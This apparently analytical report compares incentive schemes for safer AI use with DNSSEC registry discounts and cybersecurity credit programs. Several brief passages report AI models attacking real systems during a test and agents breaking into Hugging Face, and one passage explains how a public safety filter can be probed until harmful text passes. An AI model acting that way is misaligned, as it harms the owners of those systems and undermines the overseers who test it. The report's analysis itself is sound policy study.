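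Because of the daily limit, the discount depends heavily on how many tokens a customer uses. A developer who stays under the limit pays nothing. The application that uses a billion tokens a month would get 30 percent of them free on Luna but only 3 percent on Sol. Such a limit could attract many small developers to a safer setting at a predictable cost to the provider, but it gives large customers little reason to switch.

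xAI has offered teams $150 a month in credits for sharing their requests, which would buy about 100 million tokens of its Grok 4.3 model at Bedrock's prices. xAI's *Free Credits Program* required a team to have spent at least $5 and did not let it opt out later. It excluded teams in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, probably because of their data protection laws. It is unclear whether the offer is still open.

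OpenRouter's 1 percent discount has no limit. Under its terms, developers agree to let OpenRouter use their prompts and answers to improve its product, which is more than being counted in popularity rankings. The discount would save the billion-token application $110 a month on Sol and $4.40 on Luna.

None of the three companies seems to have published how many developers accepted. OpenAI has kept its program going for well over a year past the original end date and has added new models, so it presumably thinks the data is worth the tokens. We still can't tell how many developers the tokens persuaded, because some might share their data for free. Anthropic has a similar program for sessions with its coding tool, and its *About the Development Partner Program* mentions no payment.

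OpenAI could use its own records to measure how free tokens affect data sharing. The allowance quadruples between the second and third usage tiers, so it could compare the fraction of organizations that share their data just below the third-tier threshold with the fraction just above it. If the two were about equal, the extra tokens would be having little effect. This would probably be the cheapest available test of whether developers change a setting for money.

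### What a seller can verify

OpenAI can offer free tokens because it can see which traffic it is allowed to use. Its billing system applies the free price only to projects that share their data, so developers don't have to send in proof. The 10 percent surcharge for regional processing works similarly because developers send those requests to a different address. A seller could also price a safety filter this way if it ran the filter on its own servers.

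Sellers can also refuse service to customers who haven't chosen a required setting. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for a time, and AWS's Bedrock service checks for this automatically. If a customer has not chosen the setting that shares data with Anthropic, AWS lists the model as "unavailable".

Safeguards that leave the final decision to the developer are harder to verify. OpenAI can see that a developer requested moderation scores, but not whether the developer's software acted on them. A discount for requesting scores would reward developers even if they just added a line of code and ignored the result. Azure's filters block content on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can be more certain that the safeguard was applied. But Azure lets developers choose a different filter for each request, so a discount would have to apply to individual requests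 rather than whole accounts.

A seller can't see whether a filter is running on the developer's own computer. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets a developer prove a filter ran there. The developer loads a public program containing the filter into a sealed part of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the program's code. The developer then loads their own agent, which can stay secret. When the agent answers, the hardware signs a document containing the code's fingerprint and another fingerprint of the request and answer. Anyone can compare the first fingerprint with the public code and the second with the text they received.

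The researchers tried changing the filter's code, the signed document and the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. The sealed computer cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one, and responses took about a third longer. The difference in cost is about $130 a month, which is around 1 percent of the Sol bill in the earlier example but 30 percent of the Luna bill.

However, the proof shows only that the filter ran. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can test harmful text against it until some gets through. A developer could also prove that one product uses the filter while running another product without it. A sponsor could handle this by paying only for answers that come with a proof, but it would be simpler to start with filters on the seller's servers.

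### What shared data adds to safety, and who loses privacy

In exchange for free tokens, OpenAI mainly gets data for training and testing models. This can help with safety, because Anthropic's tests missed severe misconduct by Mythos 5, and real traffic should make tests more realistic. The shared data helps less with catching misuse. OpenAI already keeps API traffic logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, without giving free tokens in return, and developers with something to hide can decline the tokens or share only a harmless project.

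To catch misuse, a lab needs some record from customers who would rather not share their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intent sometimes becomes clear only across several interactions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but add up to an attempted cyberattack.

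Anthropic made this kind of record a condition of access instead of paying for it. Since June 2026, customers of its strongest models have had to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when they use the models through another company's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Business customers objected, although Anthropic said a tamper-proof log would record every time a reviewer opened the data. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without giving its staff access to customers' content, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule.

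Anthropic soon partly relaxed its data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that, with Fable 5.1, the company offered eligible customers a temporary exemption until they could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. A leading lab could not hold to a safety condition on its best model for more than about three months without making exceptions, and a smaller lab would probably find it even harder. Free tokens would not have solved the problem either, because a hospital that has promised to protect its patients' records can't break that promise for $1,500 a month.

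Developers who get free tokens are often giving up other people's privacy. A developer who accepts OpenAI's offer saves money, but the messages that go to OpenAI may come from the developer's customers. OpenAI makes developers confirm that they have permission to share the messages and asks them to leave out sensitive information, but it relies on them to comply. Google warns in *Data logging and sharing* that human reviewers may read the logs developers share. Even after a company leaves Anthropic's program, Anthropic can keep the coding sessions for up to two years.

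OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, reduces this conflict. The customer keeps the content on its own storage, software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The customer still has to trust the software, which needs to read the content. The customer also has to set up the storage and meet other technical requirements, and those costs could put off smaller companies. A credit that covered these costs would pay for misuse monitoring directly, without giving OpenAI anything to train on. OpenAI could confirm that the system was running before paying the credit, and customers with zero data retention, who are not eligible for the free-token offer, could receive it.

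## Discounts for secured internet domain names

Discounts for a setting that the seller can check have a longer history outside AI. In 2012, the organization that manages internet addresses ending in .nl began charging less for names that used a security standard called DNSSEC. Sweden already had a similar discount, and Norway introduced one a few years later. Van Rijswijk-Deij's *DNSSEC Operational Practices* reports that by late 2018, more than half of each country's names used the standard, compared with 0.7 percent of .com names. The discounts were only a few percent of an already small fee. However, many of the companies that earned them did little more than the discount required.

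### What DNSSEC does and who turns it on

When someone types in a bank's web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the bank's server. Their internet provider usually runs the resolver. SIDN's *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* explains that an attacker who gets a false answer into the resolver's memory can send that person to a copy of the bank's site. DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds a digital signature to the true answer, so a resolver that checks signatures can reject a forgery.

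A registry manages every name with a given ending, as SIDN does for .nl. Registrars are the companies that sell these names to people and businesses, who are called domain holders. A registrar often also runs the servers that answer lookups for its customers' names, which makes it their "operator". It can then sign thousands of names at once without asking the holders to do anything. It also has to send the registry a fingerprint of each signing key. Unless the registry publishes that fingerprint, resolvers can't confirm that the key belongs to the name, and the signature is practically useless.

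At first, internet providers saw little point in checking signatures until many domain names had them, and registrars saw little point in signing names until providers checked. Toet's *DNSSEC for .nl*, a 2012 presentation for SIDN, describes this problem and names the initial investment as the registrars' biggest obstacle. SIDN had planned to rely on teaching registrars about the standard, but changed its mind in 2011 after Sweden's registry reported good results from paying registrars.

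### The Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian discounts

Sources disagree about when the Dutch discount began. Toet gives July 1, 2012, and SIDN confirmed the year in its annual report for 2012. A later SIDN article, *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, gives 2015, but the Internet Society (2014) had already linked the discount to 2 million signed names in December 2014. The 2015 date is almost certainly a mix-up with the Registrar Scorecard, a broader program of payments to registrars. That program started at the beginning of 2015, according to SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard*, and later included the DNSSEC discount.

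The reported amounts also differ. Toet puts the discount at about 8 percent. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) gives €0.28 per name per year, and *DNSSEC for .nl* (Henneke, 2019) gives €0.20. All three figures can be right. The wholesale price of a .nl name was €3.40 a year in 2019, according to *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019), and €0.28 is about 8 percent of that. The €0.20 figure is probably a reduced rate, because SIDN lowered the payment in the second half of 2018 (SIDN Labs, *Platform Internetstandaarden RSC email en IPv6 onderzoek*, 2018).

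Multiplying the payment by the number of signed names gives a rough yearly cost:

July 2017: 2.83 million × €0.28 = €792,000

End of 2018: 3.12 million × €0.20 = €624,000

These figures are probably slightly too high, because some registrars did not take part. They are consistent with SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard yields great results*, which gives a total of just over €1.5 million for all the registry's incentives in 2018. The 2017 figure is about 4 percent of SIDN's yearly revenue.

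Sweden's registry took 10 kronor, about $1.10, off the yearly fee for each correctly signed name, though Chung and colleagues were unsure whether the discount was still running in 2017. Norway's registry, Norid, took 10 percent off the fee for names that stayed signed for a whole year. It gave the discount twice a year for two years and added a final bonus in December 2017.

The money went to registrars, not domain holders. According to Toet, SIDN chose an amount that would cover a registrar's investment but was too small to give the holder a noticeable discount.

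### Large operators did most of the signing

*Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment* (Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018), the main study of these discounts, analyzed daily measurements of every signed name ending in .nl, .se, .com, .net or .org. Only .nl and .se offered discounts. The data covered 18 months for .nl, 14 for .se and 29 for the other three. On the last day, July 31, 2017, operators had signed 52 percent of the 5.4 million .nl names and 51 percent of the 1.4 million .se names, but only 0.8 percent of the 117 million .com names.

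They also compared large operators, which together ran 80 percent of the names in a zone, with small ones.

| Zone | Discount | Names signed, large operators | Names signed, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se | Yes | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Large operators signed far more than small ones only in the zones with a discount. Setting up the software costs about the same for a thousand names as for a million, but the payment grows with every name. The Dutch company TransIP had about 597,000 signed .nl names, which would earn it about €167,000 a year at 28 cents each. An operator with 1,000 names would earn €280 a year, less than the cost of an engineer's time to set up the system.

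A few companies therefore decided whether to sign the names of millions of domain holders. Fourteen operators ran over 80 percent of the signed .nl names, and three ran over 80 percent of the signed .se names. In Norway, ten registrars had 98.4 percent of the signed names in September 2018.

Most domain holders did not secure their names when they had to act themselves. Chung and colleagues found that 26 percent of names at the French registrar OVH were signed, although signing was free and customers only had to ask for it. At GoDaddy, which charged $35 a year, 0.02 percent were signed. The internet company Cloudflare required customers to request signing and then pass the link on to their registrar. Only 1.9 percent of the names it handled had a signing key, and about 40 percent of those lacked the link. The Dutch registrar Antagonist, which signed names by default, had fully secured 95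 percent of its .nl names.

### What the discount did not require

Le and colleagues then checked the signed names against NIST's recommendations. Large operators did fairly well on choices they had to make only once. In .nl, 98 percent of large operators' names had a main key of the recommended length, compared with 99 percent for small operators, and 77 percent used a recommended algorithm, compared with 87 percent for small operators.

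Large operators did much worse at replacing their keys, which they had to do repeatedly. Most of them signed their answers with a short, 1,024-bit key, which NIST recommends replacing every 90 days so that an attacker has less time to crack it. Only 8 percent of large operators' signed .nl names met this recommendation, compared with 39 percent for small operators. In .se the figures were 6 and 43 percent. Most of the names that fell short had kept the same key throughout the study.

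Replacing a key takes several steps over several days, and a mistake can make a website unreachable for anyone whose provider checks signatures. The discount did not require replacing keys, so an operator that kept its old ones earned the same money with less risk of an outage. The domain names still had some protection, because an old key stops any attacker who can't crack it. Van Rijswijk-Deij describes keys of this length as borderline secure.

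The same operators also signed many names in .com, .net and .org, where nobody paid them to. About half of those signed names lacked the link needed for a signature to work. Le and colleagues suggest that operators signed all the names they managed so that they would qualify for discounts in their home country's domain, then left out the link where it earned them nothing.

Loopia, a Swedish registrar, is the clearest example. IETF's *Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment* reports that Loopia had signed 131,726 names in these three zones, and that only one had the link, which was invalid. Chung and colleagues bought a .com name from Loopia and found that the company signed it automatically but didn't send the link. When they moved a Loopia .com name to their own server and asked for the link, Loopia supplied it. The Dutch telecom company KPN did the same. Both companies could supply the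 link in .com, but they did so by default only in their home country's zone, where they were paid for it.

TransIP, by contrast, fully secured 99 percent of its names in every zone where it was the registrar, including .com. An engineer at SIDN attributes this to the Dutch discount, because TransIP switched on DNSSEC to earn it. The discount therefore also led TransIP to secure some names that SIDN did not manage or pay for.

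### Paying for a measured proxy

SIDN wanted fewer people to end up on forged websites, so it paid for a measurable proxy, signed domain names. The Dutch and Swedish registries tested every signed name daily for valid keys, signatures and links, and a registrar with too many errors could lose future discounts. An operator could pass these tests every day without ever having replaced a key.

The number of signed names also overstates how many people DNSSEC protects. A signature stops a forgery only if the user's resolver checks it. When 54 percent of .nl names had signatures, resolvers checked them for only about 22 percent of Dutch users, according to SIDN. A rough estimate of the protected share of lookups is:

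share of names signed × share of users whose resolvers check = 0.54 × 0.22 = 12 percent

This assumes that people look up signed names as often as unsigned ones. The true figure was probably lower, because Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed their main names, and Dutch banks had almost completely ignored the standard, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics* recommends giving more weight to the number of lookups that DNSSEC secures.

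Paying registrars could do little about the other half of the problem, which was getting internet providers to check the signatures. Henneke reports that the providers were too big to care about SIDN's incentives and feared calls from customers whose lookups failed. KPN eventually switched on checking for all its internet customers, who made up 30 to 40 percent of Dutch internet users. This may have protected more people than several more years of signing domain names would have.

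### Whether the money caused the signing

The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) calls price incentives the main driver of DNSSEC adoption in the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic. But registries that paid for signing also promoted it in other ways, often at the same time. CENTR's *More than one million .nl domain names secured with DNSSEC* reports that SIDN let registrars automate signing from May 15, 2012, six weeks before the discount began. In June, the Dutch government told its agencies to use DNSSEC or explain why not. PowerDNS, a widely used program for running name servers, also began to support the standard.

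Norid paid for a two-day training course and added DNSSEC to the free software it gives registrars. It also clarified its contract so that registrars could sign names without first getting each holder's consent, which may have mattered as much as the money.

SIDN concentrated its help on the five to ten most interested large registrars, and contacted each of them about 25 times a year. These registrars might have signed more domain names than small ones even without the discount, so the gap between large and small operators is weaker evidence that the discount worked than it seems.

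Loopia and KPN provide better evidence. Each used the same staff and software in every zone but finished securing names by default only in zones where it was paid to. Training and free software can't explain this difference, because they would have helped with .com names too. Pressure from a national registry still could, since SIDN, which runs .nl, had reason to press KPN about .nl names but not about .com names.

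In Switzerland, registrars seem to have responded before a price difference took effect. According to Switch's *Committed to a secure DNS in Switzerland*, the Swiss regulator asked Switch, the registry, to set up an incentive program when 8 percent of .ch names were signed. The program began in 2022, but the share had already reached 35 percent by the end of 2021. Switch attributes the growth mainly to registrars signing all their clients' names as part of the program, so they were probably preparing for a payment they knew was coming.

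The Dutch discount was cheap even if it caused only part of the signing. If .nl would otherwise have stayed at .com's 0.8 percent, the discount caused almost all the signing and cost SIDN about 28 cents a year for each additional signed name. If training, promotion and other causes explain half of the increase, the cost rises to 57 cents, or 17 percent of the wholesale price. By comparison, in the earlier estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra, moving a token to the safer model cost nearly twice the token's list price.

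Much of the difference comes from how little the registrars had to give up. Once a registrar had set up its software, signing another name cost almost nothing, and its customers kept their names and websites. Developers usually have to give up much more to change models.

### Norway after the discount ended

In Norway, the share of domain names with DNSSEC signatures stayed high after the bonuses ended. *Norway's .NO Passes 22,000 DNSSEC-signed Domains* (York, 2014) reported that about 3.5 percent of the country's names were signed in December 2014, soon after Norid introduced DNSSEC. In November 2018, almost a year after the last bonus, the share was 58 percent. Norid's chief executive, Hilde Thunem, said that registrars had signed a large share within a few months of the launch and that the share had stayed at that level.

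Registrars probably kept signing new names as well as leaving old ones signed. About 12 percent of Switzerland's .ch names in 2025 were new that year. If Norway's turnover was similar and registrars had stopped signing new names, the share of Norwegian names that were signed would have fallen by about 7 percentage points in the first year.

Continuing to sign names was easy because the software signed new ones automatically and switching it off would have taken work. Norway is therefore good evidence that a one-time investment can outlast a subsidy, but we can learn little from it about tasks that take repeated effort, such as replacing keys. Large Dutch and Swedish operators neglected to replace theirs even while the discounts were available.

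### How registries changed their conditions

SIDN added payments for email security in July 2018. It paid 16 cents per name for DMARC, a standard that helps mail servers detect forged senders, and 4 cents for STARTTLS, which encrypts mail between servers. In six months, the number of names using DMARC rose from 36,000 to 470,000, and STARTTLS spread to almost 62 percent of .nl names.

SIDN then required registrars to use DANE as well as STARTTLS to earn the STARTTLS payment. DANE lets the sending server confirm that it has reached the right mail server. Only 7.5 percent of names had both in January 2020, so most names that had qualified under the old rule would have failed the new one. The share reached 11.9 percent a year later, after SIDN had temporarily raised the payment, according to SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard has a positive impact on all fronts*.

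SIDN tightened the conditions for its DNSSEC payment and reduced the amount over several years, and saw no harm to growth in signed names. The signed share rose from 54.8 to 55.9 percent during 2020. By then SIDN was probably paying mostly for signatures that registrars would have kept anyway. But growth is a poor way to judge the stricter conditions, because their purpose is to improve quality. SIDN also planned a new payment for names in good technical order, which would require DNSSEC.

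Denmark's registry tries to use its contract to deal with minimal compliance. Under Punktum dk's *Incentive agreement* (2026), registrars earn 2 kroner a year for each signed name, and the registry counts signed names on the last day of every month. If a registrar handles its names in a way that circumvents the agreement's purpose, the registry can end the agreement and demand unjustified payments back. The registry could use this clause against a registrar that signed names only for the monthly count. The clause would be harder to use against one that left its old keys in place, because the agreement does not require new ones.

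In Switzerland, the owners of unsigned names help pay for the program. The extra charge for these names raised 1.54 million francs in 2025. Switch kept 445,000 francs for its own costs and outside monitoring, and set aside 1.1 million to refund to registrars. The standard for earning a refund changes, so registrars can't keep collecting refunds for the same work. More than 90 percent of signed .ch names use a newer type of key that van Rijswijk-Deij recommends because it can safely stay in place for decades. Registrars therefore no longer have to replace keys regularly, a task that large Dutch operators neglected.

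Still, growth has nearly stopped. The Swiss target was 60 percent by the end of 2026, but the share was 52.7 percent in January, and Switch expected little more growth. Large Swiss registrars had already signed every name they could. Large foreign registrars do too little of their business in .ch names for signing to be worth the effort.

### What carries over to AI

As with domain names, a few intermediaries choose the default settings for many AI customers. A cloud company or aggregator could turn on a safeguard for thousands of developers at once, so paying it might achieve more than offering each developer a discount. But the sponsor would have to matter to the intermediary's business. Amazon could be as indifferent to a small country offering a few cents per thousand requests as foreign registrars were to Switch.

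A small payment is most likely to work when a setting costs little to keep on and customers hardly notice it. OpenAI's safety identifiers meet these conditions better than a filter does. Signing a .nl name doesn't restrict what its owner can do, but a filter sometimes refuses harmless requests, so a host that switched one on for everyone could lose customers. SIDN also had no competitor for .nl names, while a developer who dislikes one lab's terms can buy from another.

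The biggest difference is that DNSSEC is easier to test than model safety. A DNSSEC signature is either valid or not, and an outsider can check millions of names a day without the registrars' help. There is no agreed test for the safety of a model, and outsiders usually can't see which settings a developer uses. The DNSSEC test was reliable, but it did not cover key replacement, so the registries still paid for names with neglected keys.

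A program that paid hosts for having a filter switched on would probably run into the same problem. Hosts would install the filter once and have little reason to update it as people found new ways around it. The sponsor could instead base each payment on how many recent attacks the filter blocked, testing it with examples the host had not seen. A host could pass that test by blocking almost everything, so the sponsor would also have to limit how many harmless requests the filter could refuse.

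## Credits for defensive security work

Labs have also offered large credits specifically for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits in April 2026, and OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access that September. These credits help trusted people do defensive work with models that would be riskier in the wrong hands, but they don't steer anyone toward a safer model. Still, the lab has to check who receives the credits and for what purpose, as it might have to with a safety credit.

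### What Anthropic gave, and to whom

Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, the company gave selected defenders access through a program it describes in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access.

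Participants could spend the $100 million in credits only on Mythos Preview. Once the credits ended, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software. Of this, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which said the money would help pay for build systems and security processes, among other things.

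Assuming four input tokens for every output token, a million tokens of Mythos Preview cost $45 (0.8 × $25 + 0.2 × $125), so the credits would buy about 2.2 trillion tokens. Split equally, the first 50 or so participants would get about $2 million each. Andesite, a security company, cites an example from Anthropic in which finding one significant flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost about $20,000 in tokens. At that price, $2 million would pay for about 100 such searches.

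In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The announcement mentioned no new credits. If the original $100 million had to cover all the organizations, the average would fall to $500,000 each.

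### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has not published how much of the credit participants spent. Even if they had spent all $100 million by then, each serious flaw would have cost at most $10,000 in credits, and the real figure was probably far lower.

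Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company concluded that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws. It expected more fixes soon, though, because maintainers normally get 90 days to repair a flaw.

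Over roughly the same period, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies were fixing their own code. Having staff who could make the repairs evidently mattered more than using the strongest model.

The backlog then grew, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's public record gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, bringing the totals to 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

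These totals make the program look worse than it was. Most of the findings were not yet public, so few outsiders could have acted on them. VulnCheck itself counted 442 officially cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the company's record. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the record omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later count by Anthropic of 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, which is still only about one in eight.

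A simple formula shows why more credits might not help:

flaws fixed per month = the smaller of (valid flaws reported, flaws maintainers can repair)

Suppose maintainers receive 100 valid reports a month and can fix 20 of the reported flaws. Doubling the credits might bring 200 reports, but maintainers would still fix only 20 flaws. If funders instead paid for enough help to fix 30, ten more flaws would be fixed each month. Credits can add some repair capacity, because many Glasswing partners use the model to write patches, but somebody still has to review each patch.

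Cheap scanning can even use up time that maintainers need for repairs. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the service's reports. Its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet judged the other nine. If each report took two hours to check, they spent 50 hours on the 25 they had judged.

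Labs have a reason to give credits even when labor is scarcer than compute, because credits cost them less than their face value. At the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues estimated, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic about $27 million to honor. In cash, $27 million would pay 135 engineers for a year at $200,000 each, while the $4 million that Anthropic donated would pay 20.

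Anthropic has since moved some of its support toward repairs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers, with patching as one of three priorities. This support still comes as tokens, so it helps most with work a model can do.

### OpenAI's larger program

OpenAI started smaller. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered $10 million in API credits to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised far more.

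| Promise in 2026 | Amount | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws |
| Anthropic, April | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Makers and maintainers of critical software |
| Anthropic, August | $35 million in credits | Organizations helping open-source maintainers |
| OpenAI, September | $1 billion in subsidized access | Essential services and others with small security budgets |

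OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, or about $167 million a month. It had approved about 2,000 organizations for Daybreak, its security program, by September. If they shared the subsidy equally, each would have to use about $83,000 a month, which a small water utility would probably struggle to do.

NATO, a very large user, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices and with the same mix of input and output, 300 billion tokens would cost $4.3 million. OpenAI would need 39 users of that size to reach its target, and more if many of the tokens were cached and therefore cheaper. A deadline for using up tokens could lead OpenAI to favor heavy users over the small organizations it wants to help, or encourage scans that nobody has time to act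 on. A target for flaws fixed would avoid both problems.

Decisions about funding and model access are separate. According to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, filling in the application form guarantees neither. Under OpenAI's current terms, paying doesn't guarantee access either.

Daybreak has two levels. Blue makes some slightly older models, such as GPT-6 Sol, less likely to refuse security work. Red does the same for the newest models and adds some models built for security, but only approved organizations can get it. Both are off until users turn them on for work that needs them. Organizations may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI requires them to verify their identity and use a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough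 to log in.

In October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into a similar program, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels. Individuals can get only the lowest. Applicants have to prove who they are and promise to follow security rules, and most have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. The US government helps review every new applicant for the highest level. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas OpenAI says defense and law enforcement organizations already use Daybreak.

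### Who would have paid anyway

Glasswing's participants got access to a new model, free tokens and, in a few cases, cash at about the same time, so the results can't show what the credits added. Access probably mattered most. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview. While Anthropic was turning organizations away, the credits could only have led those already admitted to use the model more.

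Many of the first participants could easily have paid. An average of $2 million is a trivial expense for Apple, Microsoft or JPMorganChase, and a single undiscovered flaw could cost them more. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program probably would not have spent even $20,000. Since August, Anthropic has charged companies on its Enterprise plan normal token rates to scan their code with Mythos 5, so it at least expected some companies to pay.

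The difference matters for additionality, the share of subsidized use that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose companies that would have paid full price used $70 million of the credits, and groups that would have bought nothing used $30 million. Anthropic gave up $70 million in sales to the companies. Serving the other groups cost it about 27 cents per dollar of use, or $8.1 million:

cost per dollar of additional use = ($70 million + $8.1 million) ÷ $30 million = $2.60

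If Anthropic had given credits only to the groups that could not pay, each dollar of additional use would have cost it 27 cents. The 70–30 split is hypothetical, because Anthropic has not published who used the credits. The estimate may also understate the benefit of giving credits to the large companies. Free tokens let a security team start scanning without waiting for a budget, and starting a few weeks earlier can matter when attackers may soon have similar models.

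Anthropic could learn more from its own records by comparing each participant's use before and after their credits ran out. OpenAI could run a better test by giving access to everyone who qualifies, funding a random half of those who ask for both access and funding, and comparing how many flaws each half fixes. This would measure the effect of funding separately from that of access. OpenAI's form already asks applicants whether they need access, funding or both, according to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*.

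### Paying for fewer safeguards

A safety discount would usually pay developers to keep a filter on, but defender credits often go to people for whom the lab has loosened its filters. The credits can still reduce harm, because organizations need the same knowledge of flaws to repair their software as attackers need to exploit it. The benefit depends on who uses the model and what they do with the results.

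Labs can check who a user is more easily than what the user intends. OpenAI notes, for example, that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone who wants to break into a system. A record of past repairs, which OpenAI asked for in February, is some evidence of good intentions. But vetting users doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems during a test.

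Anthropic's scanning product limits what customers can do rather than relying only on their promises. Mythos 5 reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it to write an attack. A person has to approve every repair. A lab could discount a restricted product like this for many more customers than it could vet individually. The discount would favor a safer configuration, unlike the credits for direct access to Mythos.

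### Favoring large firms, and marketing

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* calls Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium". Some of its members sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic has been working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, but in October it was not yet reviewing other companies' applications to sell products built through the verification program. A startup with a better idea might therefore have to wait while an established rival went ahead.

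Anthropic replies that flaws in widely used software endanger everyone who relies on it, so fixing Microsoft's or Cisco's code protects many small organizations too. This is a good reason to admit large firms first, but a much weaker reason to give them free tokens, because Anthropic could have admitted them and charged them. The later programs seem to target credits better, since they reserve most of them for groups with less money.

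Critics also suspect the labs of advertising. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity wrote that the lack of evidence at launch made him wonder whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) points out that OpenAI made its promise while facing criticism over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. A promise in credits also sounds more generous than it is, because the lab counts the credits at list price.

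Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, nevertheless called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Stamos expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 at building attacks, though Opus was not Anthropic's strongest model. The work was therefore urgent, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are hard to dismiss as advertising. The repairs are evidence that the model was useful, but they don't establish that Mozilla needed free tokens to use it.

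## Chinese city vouchers for registered models

Labs vet the people who receive security credits, but some Chinese local governments subsidize AI only if the model has passed an official check. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, pays up to half of what local organizations spend on AI models if they use a model service registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This is the closest thing yet to a government discount for safer models. But the CAC both regulates and censors China's internet, and its registration process tests for forbidden content far more than for dangerous abilities.

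### How E-Town's voucher works

In 2024, E-Town promised 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year in model vouchers. Its guide for the first half of 2026, 北京经开区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), sets out the current rules. Companies, public institutions and nonprofits can apply if they operate inside the zone's 225 square kilometers and have had no major penalties in the past three years. They must use the model in a field such as healthcare, manufacturing or government services, and get good results that others could copy.

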